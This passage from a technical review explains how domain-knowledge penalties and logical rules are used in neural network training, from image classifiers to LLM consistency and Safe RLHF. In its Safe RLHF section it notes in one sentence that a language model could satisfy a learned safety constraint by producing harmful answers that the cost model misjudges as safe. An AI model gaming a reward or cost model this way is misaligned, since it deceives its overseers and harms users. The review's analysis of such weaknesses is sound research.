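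The second rule also shows how many violations a search can miss. For networks trained with Gödel logic, a search that followed the Gödel penalty found no violation for 94.7% of images. When Flinkow and colleagues searched the same networks using QLL instead, that figure fell to 0.3%, and the verifier couldn't prove the rule for any image. For networks trained with DL2, the DL2 search found no violation for 70.4% of images and the QLL search found none for 23.1%, while the verifier proved the rule for 10.4%. The 2025 results for MNIST and the drone also came from searches that used the training logic, so they may be far too high.

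DL2 did better when the allowed changes were smaller. With changes half as large, the verifier proved the clothing rule for 85.6% of images with DL2, 54.0% with ordinary training and 99.8% with QLL.

It is less clear how much of this is due to knowledge. The first two rules require only that the network still give the correct label after small changes to the image, a requirement the labels already imply. Adversarial training, an older method, does something similar without rules by minimising the ordinary loss on the altered image where that loss is highest. Flinkow and colleagues compared the logics with a network trained without altered images. Adding an adversarially trained network would have separated the benefit of the rules from that of training on altered images.

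### Rules that expose an attack

A penalty doesn't control a network's answers far from the training data, and Melacci and colleagues used this to detect attacks. If an altered image is far from that data, the network's answers may contradict each other, which reveals the attack.

Melacci and colleagues' networks give each image several labels, and rules connect the labels. The rule "every cat is an animal" has the penalty cat × (1 − animal), where "cat" and "animal" are the network's scores for those labels. If an attacker changes a picture of a motorbike until the network scores "cat" at 0.9 but "animal" at only 0.2, the penalty is 0.72. The system adds up the penalties from all the rules and rejects the image if the total is above a threshold. They chose the threshold so that the system rejected about 10% of ordinary validation images.

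Researchers tested the penalty on images of animals with their characteristics, CIFAR-100 with its broader categories, and objects with their parts. Only 30% of the training images had labels. On unaltered images, the penalty raised the F1 score of the stronger network from 98.6 to 99.2 on animals, from 59.3 to 64.0 on CIFAR-100, and from 69.1 to 71.0 on objects. To test robustness, they trained a copy of the network on similar data and altered images to fool the copy. This simulated an attacker who knew the network's design but none of the rules, except that some classes exclude each other. The penalty made the networks somewhat harder to fool, but rejection improved the results much more.

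The scoring makes the rejection step look more effective than it is. Melacci and colleagues counted rejecting an unaltered image as an error, but rejecting an altered image as a success, however slight the change. The roughly 10% of images that the system would have rejected anyway therefore counted as successes once the attacker changed them at all.

Detection worked least well on CIFAR-100, where the rules only place each class in a broader category. The model often assigned an altered image both a wrong class and the wrong category that class belongs to, which broke no rule. On the animal images, where the rules are more varied, detection improved as Melacci and colleagues added more rules.

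An attacker who knows the rules can add the penalty to the attack's own objective, and so search for an altered image that the network gets wrong without breaking the rules, such as a motorbike that it labels both "cat" and "animal". This always succeeds if the attacker is allowed to change the image enough. Rejection helped much less against this attack, although on the animal images the attacker still needed larger changes to fool the network trained with rules. Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't know the rules. That may be true of specialist knowledge, but anyone can guess a rule such as "cats are animals", so keeping such rules secret gives little protection.

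### When the knowledge is wrong

In theory, even a slightly wrong law eventually does more harm than good if its weight stays fixed as the data grow. Melacci and colleagues tested wrong rules by corrupting their animal knowledge base in three ways, then attacking the resulting networks. They altered the conditions or conclusions of four rules, added four false rules, or weakened four conclusions by adding a wrong animal, for example changing "zebra" to "zebra or tiger".

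Training with any of the corrupted versions made the network less accurate under attack than training with the correct rules. Adding false rules did more harm than altering existing ones and, surprisingly, weakening the rules' conclusions did the most. The weakened rules had originally been among those that tied an animal's features to its name. A weakened conclusion such as "zebra or tiger" is still true of every zebra, but it lets the network confuse the two animals without any penalty. Rules can therefore lose much of their value by becoming vague, even if they remain true.

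Rejection still helped with all three corrupted versions of the knowledge base when the attacker didn't know the rules, because it adds up violations across all the rules, and the correct ones partly made up for the corrupted ones. It worked better on a network trained without the corrupted rules than on one trained with them. A network trained on a false rule learns to satisfy it, so checking the network's answers against that rule reveals less. If the quality of the rules is in doubt, using them only for checking may be safer than training on them.

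The intensive-care model still benefited from domain knowledge when a quarter of the statements were reversed, but not when half were. However, that knowledge was applied through a projection. A penalty might tolerate more errors because the model can still fit labels that contradict it.

Lowering λ is the simplest protection against false rules, but it weakens the true ones too. A Lagrange multiplier would give a false rule more influence the longer the labels contradicted it. Melacci and colleagues allow a separate weight for each rule and suggest basing it on how certain the rule is. They set nearly all of these weights to 1 in their experiments, so they didn't test whether this helps. PRIME, the model for health records, learns from the labels how much each risk factor should count. Modelers then don't have to trust the prior knowledge as much in advance, but it also adds less information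 beyond what is already in the data.

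## Does the penalty make models more interpretable?

Researchers often give interpretability as a reason for adding domain knowledge. Oneto and Chicco, for instance, write that building biological or medical principles into training helps people interpret the resulting models. But "interpretable" can mean several different things:

- The model's outputs agree with known rules.
- The model's feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction, look sensible to an expert.
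- People can follow how the model reaches a decision, well enough to notice when it is wrong.

A penalty on outputs supports only the claim about rules. Suppose two blood tests have the same value for every patient in the training data. One model predicts risk from the first test alone, and another applies the same function to the second. Their outputs are identical for all these patients, so the data term and the knowledge penalty are also identical. But the first model's predictions are attributed entirely to the first test and the second model's to the second test, and their predictions will differ for patients whose two test values differ.

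Penalties like SEANN's are a partial exception, because they constrain how the output changes with a particular input. But they don't make the network's internal steps easier to follow. Intermediate outputs with familiar names can also have the wrong meanings, as happens with reasoning shortcuts.

### Penalising the explanation

To control which inputs a model uses, researchers can put its explanation into the loss. The best-known version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. An expert marks the inputs that should be irrelevant, and the loss adds

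λ Σ [ A × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂x ]²

The outer sum runs over every input x of every example. A is 1 if the expert marked that input and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model with a numerical output, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient with respect to x₂ is just w₂, so if the expert marks x₂ as irrelevant, the penalty is λw₂² per example. Suppose the label y has mean 0 and variance 1, and x₁ is y plus independent noise with variance 0.25. In the training data x₂ is a decoy that always equals y, but in later use it is unrelated to y. Training then minimises

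(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.25w₁² + λw₂²

The first two parts are the expected squared error on the training data.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Error with the decoy intact | Error with a random decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Without the penalty, the model uses only the decoy. It fits the training data perfectly, but in later use it does worse than a model that always predicts 0, which has an error of 1. On a validation set containing the same decoy, λ = 0 would look best, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the data term and the explanation penalty are about the same size.

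For a linear model, penalizing the output's gradient with respect to one input is the same as applying an ordinary weight penalty to that input's weight. In a neural network, the gradient differs from example to example, so an expert can mark a different part of each image. However, a small gradient doesn't prove that the network ignores an input. For an input x₂, the output could be flat around 0 and 1 but rise sharply in between. If the training data contained only those two values, the penalty would be zero.

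*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes training models to be robust to changes in the irrelevant inputs instead. In a test with two features, the resulting classifier almost completely ignored the irrelevant one. The most harmful change is hard to find when there are many irrelevant inputs, and combining the method with a regulariser worked much better.

### The decoy experiments

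Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each MNIST image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network had 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST, but only 55% when trained and tested with the squares. Penalising the gradients inside the squares brought accuracy back to its level on ordinary MNIST.

In another test, the researchers attached measurements of flowers to records of breast tumours so that each type of flower corresponded to one diagnosis. Without the penalty, removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%; with it, accuracy barely changed.

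In both cases, the researchers had planted the decoy and knew where it was. For cases where nobody knows the decoy's location, they proposed training one network, then training a second with a penalty on its gradients wherever the first network's were largest, and letting an expert choose between the two. On the decoy digits, the second network already reached the ordinary accuracy.

Later methods use other kinds of attribution. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes some that use attention weights, which control how strongly a language model draws on each word, and others that use Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image. Its own method gets the target attributions from a large language model because human annotation is expensive. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) notes that methods relying on hand-drawn masks are hard to scale up for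 the same reason.

### Do better maps mean better models?

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested explanation penalties on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, and 90% of those in the test data came from another. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A network that had learned to recognise the hospital or the direction would therefore fail on the test images.

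They compared several ways of using a mask that marks the relevant region:

- Ross's penalty
- GradMask, which penalises gradients of the difference between the two class scores outside the region
- ActDiff, which penalises differences between the network's hidden activations for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled
- training only on the shuffled copies

The overlap in the table is the area shared by the mask and the most important pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

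| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the heart images, GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUC and overlap. Training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC but slightly lowered the overlap. On the pneumonia images, GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUC there, though its maps were worse than those from ordinary training. Ross's penalty had little effect on the maps and didn't help the networks generalise.

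In a synthetic test, where the misleading feature was a box in a corner, models with better maps did generalise better. But the hospital and the direction of an X-ray can affect the whole image, including the part inside the mask. A map can therefore highlight the lungs while the network still uses them to recognise the direction.

Viviano and colleagues warn that they used small samples and large differences between training and test data. The heart mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so overlap with it is a crude measure of whether a model relies on medically relevant parts of the image.

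One reply is that a plausible map should improve predictions only if it is also faithful, meaning that it highlights the inputs the model depends on. This argument comes from the paper on VisFIS, a method that combines attribution penalties with training on altered images. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) examined it using pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. In training, a coloured square, the background or an overall tint matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the main test, the match was random.

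Penalties on attributions raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These gains are probably too high, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose each λ by its accuracy on the test with random matches. The extra copies helped less when the misleading feature was a tint, because removing the background doesn't remove the tint from the clothing.

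Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering the pixels that each map ranked as important and checking how much the output changed. In one case, the full VisFIS combination made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing. Its maps looked better but were less faithful. They conclude that training had shifted the explanation towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. An ordinary network's map can be faithful because it highlights the misleading square, so penalising that map may hide the network's reliance on the square from developers who need to know about it.

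They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They don't reject attribution penalties altogether, and cite work by Talies and colleagues on finding crack tips, which took its target attributions from the physical stress around the crack. Targets like these are more closely tied to the right answer than an outline of where a person would look.

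### Steering a network towards known genes

The same problem arises when the knowledge is a list of genes. *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation* (Baek, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BioExPL, which uses genes already linked to a disease. For every pair of patients, it computes one distance from the known genes and another from the activations in a hidden layer. It divides each set of distances by its largest value, then penalises the squared differences between the two sets.

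Suppose the pairwise distances between three patients are 2, 4 and 4 on the known genes and 3, 3 and 1 in the hidden layer. Dividing each set by its largest distance gives 0.5, 1 and 1 for the genes and 1, 1 and 0.33 for the hidden layer. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.25 + 0 + 0.44 = 0.69. Training to reduce it gives patients with similar known genes similar hidden activations, but doesn't directly penalise the use of other genes.

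Baek and colleagues first used simulated data with 100 inputs, of which five affected the outcome, and included only three of the five in the penalty. The error fell by 47% at the best λ. The average share of total attribution rose from 1.7% to 5.9% for each of the three. The penalty left out two relevant inputs. The share for the one that interacted with one of the three rose from 2.4% to 5.6%, while the share for the other rose only from 4.6% to 4.8%. The 95 irrelevant inputs together still had about 72% of the attribution, down from 88%.

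They then predicted survival from gene activity in ten cancer datasets, using three kinds of network. The table gives the average C-index over the ten datasets. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly. The last two columns give the number of known genes among the 100 with the highest attributions for liver cancer.

| Network | C-index, ordinary | C-index, random genes | C-index, known genes | Known genes in top 100, ordinary | Known genes in top 100, BioExPL |
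|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox-nnet | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 24 | 45 |
| DeepSurv | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.668 | 16 | 61 |
| AESurv | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 22 | 62 |

The known genes improved predictions more than random ones did, so the choice of genes mattered. But random genes produced about 40% to 50% of the average gain, which suggests that much of the gain came from the general effect of the penalty. For one type of lung cancer, Cox-nnet's score rose from 0.483 to 0.511 with random genes and to 0.514 with known ones.

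The increase in known genes among the top 100 is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the penalty trained the hidden layer to reflect those genes. The 16 to 24 known genes that the ordinary networks found are better evidence that the genes matter, because those networks' loss did not favour them.

Baek and colleagues also searched the medical literature for other highly ranked genes and found support for 7 to 12 per network. They don't report the same count for the ordinary networks, whose highly ranked genes may have just as much support. A stronger test would leave half of the known genes out of the penalty and check whether BioExPL ranks them higher than an ordinary network does, as the simulation did with two inputs.

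The paper's title uses the word "robust" for its interpretation, which should mean that the same genes rank highly each time someone retrains the network. The liver cancer ranking uses attributions averaged over repeated runs, so it doesn't show how much the ranking varied from run to run.

### Tests with people

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a network's explanations on clinicians. The network detects visual features that dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma, a skin cancer, if it finds at least two signs of it. The loss penalises mismatches between the network's Grad-CAM maps and regions that dermatologists had marked. The explanation names the features as well as showing their location, because a highlighted region alone doesn't show which feature the network found there.

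The network's accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. Its maps also overlapped more with the regions that clinicians chose (0.48 compared with 0.39). The clinicians' own accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the network's diagnoses, and 73.2% when they also saw its explanations, though the last increase was not statistically significant. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63.0% without, which could be due to chance. More trust is useful only if clinicians can still recognise the system's mistakes, and this study doesn't show that they could.

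A follow-up had a more positive result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed only the explanation in which the network was most confident. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, although 20 of them did worse. However, the dermatologists always saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice.

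Both studies measured the effect of showing clinicians explanations, but neither included explanations from a network trained without the penalty. Their results therefore can't show whether the penalty made the explanations more useful.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) compares models trained with and without a penalty. Its method, ExpO, samples points around an input, fits a linear function to the model's predictions there, and penalises the error of that fit. This makes simple explanations of the model more accurate. For one neighbourhood in a dataset of house prices, the explanation of the ordinary model used all 11 inputs, while that of the penalised model used seven.

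In the ExpO user study, participants had to use explanations to change a model's prediction. They found this easier with the model trained with the penalty and preferred using it. This is direct evidence that a penalty can help people work with a model, but ExpO's penalty uses no domain knowledge.

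## Can knowledge penalties be used with large language models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Computing semantic loss requires the probability that a rule holds. For a language model, this is the sum of the probabilities of every text that satisfies the rule. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. The circuits that shorten this sum for classifiers work only if each output has one fixed probability, but a token's probability in a language model depends on the tokens before it. Even the probability that a certain word comes tenth depends on every possible opening of nine tokens. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck note in *A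 Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) that computing such a probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula.

The problem disappears if software can work out which tokens a rule allows next. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) splits the ordinary loss for a token into two parts, one for choosing an allowed token and one for choosing the correct token among those allowed. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.8 and the correct one has 0.2, the first part is −log 0.8 = 0.22 and the second is −log(0.2/0.8) = 1.39, which add up to the ordinary loss of 1.61. Ordinary training therefore penalises disallowed tokens wherever it has a correct text to learn from.

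### Pseudo-semantic loss

For rules about a whole text, Ahmed and colleagues approximate the probability around one text at a time:

1. Sample a text from the model.
2. At each position, try every possible token while keeping the rest of the text fixed, and compute the probability of each version.
3. Rescale the results at each position so that they add up to one.
4. Treat the positions as independent, with these probabilities, and compute the semantic loss with a circuit.

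A 20-token text has about a million such variants, which is a lot of computation but far less than 10⁹⁴.

The traffic light from the earlier section shows that the approximation keeps some of the dependence between outputs. Suppose a model first decides whether the red lamp is on, with probability 0.5, and then gives green a 0.1 chance of being on if red is on and a 0.9 chance if red is off. The rule that both can't be on holds with probability 0.95. Around the sample "red on, green off", step 3 gives red a probability of 0.9 and green 0.1, so the estimate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. Ignoring the dependence between the lamps would give each a probability of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.75. But an estimate from one sample can be far off. Around "both off", it is 0.19.

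With the penalty, a small sequential network solved 28.2% of Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries, up from 22.4% without it. When the task was to find the lowest-weight path across a map, the penalty raised the share of correct paths from 62% to 66% and the share of valid paths from 76.6% to 79%. Switching from an ordinary image network to a sequential one, without the penalty, had increased the share of valid paths more, from 56.9% to 76.6%.

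Ahmed and colleagues then applied the loss to GPT-2, a small early language model, to penalize the probability of writing any word from a list of slurs and swear words. They combined this penalty with an existing method that fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own non-toxic text. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. In the last two columns, the software also blocked the listed words as the model wrote.

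| Training | All prompts | Toxic prompts | All, words blocked | Toxic, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 67.3 | 27.9 | 57.9 |
| Non-toxic text | 14.1 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 27.1 |
| Non-toxic text and penalty | 9.8 | 20.1 | 9.2 | 18.7 |

Over all prompts, blocking the listed words achieved most of the penalty's reduction in toxicity. On toxic prompts, the penalty reduced toxicity much more than blocking did, so its effect seems to have extended beyond the listed words. Fine-tuning had already made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the penalty didn't make it any worse. However, the toxicity scores came from an automatic classifier, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on models thousands of times larger.

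### Consistency between answers

Another way around the obstacle is to ask the model yes-or-no questions. The probability that the model answers "yes" to "Is an albatross a bird?" serves as the probability of that fact, and exact semantic loss works as it does for a classifier. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari fine-tuned models this way in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025). They had found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

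Their negation rule requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the loss is −log 0.26 = 1.35. Their implication rule also includes the fact that its condition is true. Given that an albatross is a bird, and that this implies it can fly, the only permitted answer to both "Is it a bird?" and "Can it fly?" is "yes". If the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4 = 1.02, so the rule again acts as a pseudo-label, here for both facts.

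The first experiment used Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Calanzone and colleagues trained it on facts about seven things and tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 others. With rules, it scored 0.96 for factual accuracy (F1) and satisfied 99% of the tested implications. A rival method, which uses a logic solver to repair contradictions after the model has answered, scored 0.91 on both measures. Training on the same facts without rules gave an F1 of only 0.03, but that baseline was very weak, as about 90% of the facts were false and the model had learned to classify almost everything as false. When trained on a random 10% of all the labelled facts, including the rules' conclusions, the model had an F1 of 0.89 with rules and 0.91 without.

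A second experiment fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the table, "facts" is an F1 score, "implication" and "negation" show the share of each type of rule that the answers satisfied, and the last column averages six measures, including these three.

| Model | Facts | Implication | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 70B, no fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
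| 7B, labels only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7B, negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 7B, implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7B, both rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

With both rules, the small model was more consistent on average than one ten times its size. However, the model trained with the implication rule alone learned to satisfy the rule while ignoring the word "not". It had nearly perfect scores for facts and implications, but gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time.

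The gains carried over only partly to other facts. After training on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, the model's average score on 432 narrower classes rose from 0.53 to 0.65. Its score for applying implications in reverse fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The models trained on implications were more consistent than the original model on chains of implications from a separate dataset.

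Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how the questions are worded, that the loss treats the answers as independent, and that wrong rules could make the model less consistent. They report no harm to fluency, but the Llama 2 model trained on both rules had a perplexity of 62 on ordinary text, up from 52. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the model had become noticeably worse at this. They also didn't train on shuffled rules as a control. Fu and colleagues used that control to show that random facts could help a language model as much as real ones.

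Other researchers build consistency into the training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a method called REPAIR, which removes contradictions from a set of comparisons, adds new comparisons that follow logically from the rest, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

### Are contradictions still a problem?

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) takes the probability from which semantic loss is computed and uses it to test language models instead of training them. The models tested had been trained only to predict text. They did poorly on negation and consistency, and larger models satisfied some rules less often than smaller ones.

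Ordinary training gives a strong signal because the usual loss on a text is the semantic loss for the rule "every token in this text is correct", which fixes every token. Random yes-or-no values satisfy the rule "A implies B" three times out of four, so knowing that it holds gives only 0.42 bits of information, whereas a rule that fixes ten tokens, each with two equally likely values, gives ten bits.

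Applying logic directly to token probabilities is harder than applying it to yes-or-no answers. "Airplane" is a valid way to complete "A computer is not an", but one small model gave it a probability of only 0.0055, because dozens of other words fit too. If a penalty used this number as the probability that the answer is valid, it would treat a good answer as a violation. Richardson and colleagues rescale the token probability using an estimate of how many plausible alternatives there are.

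Models trained to follow instructions have also contradicted themselves, mostly on harder questions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of problems in propositional logic but only 50% of those with nested negations. Explicit reasoning helped with the negations but caused new errors with words like "all" and "some". The paper leaves open whether training for consistency would remove the remaining errors without lowering accuracy.

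### Safety as a constrained cost

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. For example, refusing a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful.

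Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate the two. Their annotators rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harm judgements train a cost model C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The language model then has to

maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

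where d is a safety margin. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to meet this limit.

The original aim was for every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Dai, Pan and colleagues replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer meets the limit. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 would offset one with a cost of 6.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds and, starting in the second, added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful. The new prompts and judgements contributed to these improvements, so the results don't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

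A separate comparison tested seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest two sacrificed safety, and the highest three sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive multiplier still did better, as judged by GPT-4. As in the experiments of Ramirez and colleagues, the fixed penalty kept rewarding answers for becoming safer even when they were already safe enough. Dai, Pan and colleagues didn't test a penalty that applied only to violations.

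Safe RLHF is constrained training, but its cost is not prior knowledge under von Rueden and colleagues' definition. The 14 categories existed beforehand, but they reach the model only through labels, like the knowledge of an expert who labels images. The cost is also an estimate. Annotators agreed on safety 66.5% of the time, and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe. A language model could therefore meet the constraint by producing harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Nobody can inspect the cost model for mistakes as they could a written rule.

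*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. Newer methods come with proofs. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the separate reward model and proves that its algorithms converge to the best solution. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model run during training, including the altered copies used to collect feedback, to meet the constraints. With these methods, people's judgements still determine what counts as harm.

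### Language models as authors of the rules

Language models can also generate the knowledge base for another model's penalty. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) describes an early system that used a language model to draft some rules, then adjusted them during training, with a semantic loss to keep them consistent.

The most direct test is *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026), which gave 11 open-weight language models written descriptions of 18 tasks, with a list of the variables and their meanings, and asked for logical formulas. It scored each formula by how closely the outputs it permits match those permitted by an expert's formula. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.786 over several prompts and output formats, and the worst had 0.040. Asking for Python code worked better than asking for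 the formula itself. On a separate set of combinatorial problems, gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.324.

With detailed descriptions and the best format, gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were exactly equivalent to the expert's. With vaguer descriptions, 16 were usable and nine were equivalent. Detailed descriptions therefore helped a great deal, but describing a rule in full detail is already much of the expert's work.

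The researchers then trained classifiers with semantic loss and λ = 1. The table shows the F1 score for some of the tasks and the share of outputs that satisfied the expert's rules. The machine-written formulas are the ones gpt-oss-120b wrote from detailed descriptions.

| Task | F1, no penalty | F1, expert's formula | F1, machine's formula | Rules satisfied, no penalty | Rules satisfied, machine's formula |
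|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 11% | 26% |
| Sushi rankings | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 6% | 97% |
| Road users | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 65% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 94% | 99% |

Averaged over all tasks, correct machine-written formulas changed F1 by between 0 and 0.02. Sudoku was the main exception, with gains of 0.11 and 0.15 from the formulas of two language models. Those formulas are logically equivalent and have the same semantic loss, so the difference between the two gains is probably due to chance. Scores without the penalty also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over five runs. Even with the penalty, most Sudoku outputs still broke the rules.

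The effect of a wrong formula depended on whether it was too loose or too strict. Two formulas for CIFAR-10 permitted about 19 times as many outputs as they should have, but changed F1 by at most 0.01 because the classifier learned the missing rules from the labels. A formula that is too strict contradicts the labels, and one that permitted only 2% of the valid outputs lowered the share of outputs satisfying the true rules from 66% to 42%. Formulas based on vaguer descriptions slightly lowered F1 on average.

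Researchers can catch this second kind of mistake before training by checking each formula against the labels for the whole dataset, as the ROAD-R team did with its requirements, and rejecting any formula that forbids many correct answers. Software can also prevent most syntax errors. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) builds each formula piece by piece and checks every piece, and about 99% of its formulas ran without an error across 13 language models. A formula that runs can still state the wrong rule, so an expert would need to read it too.
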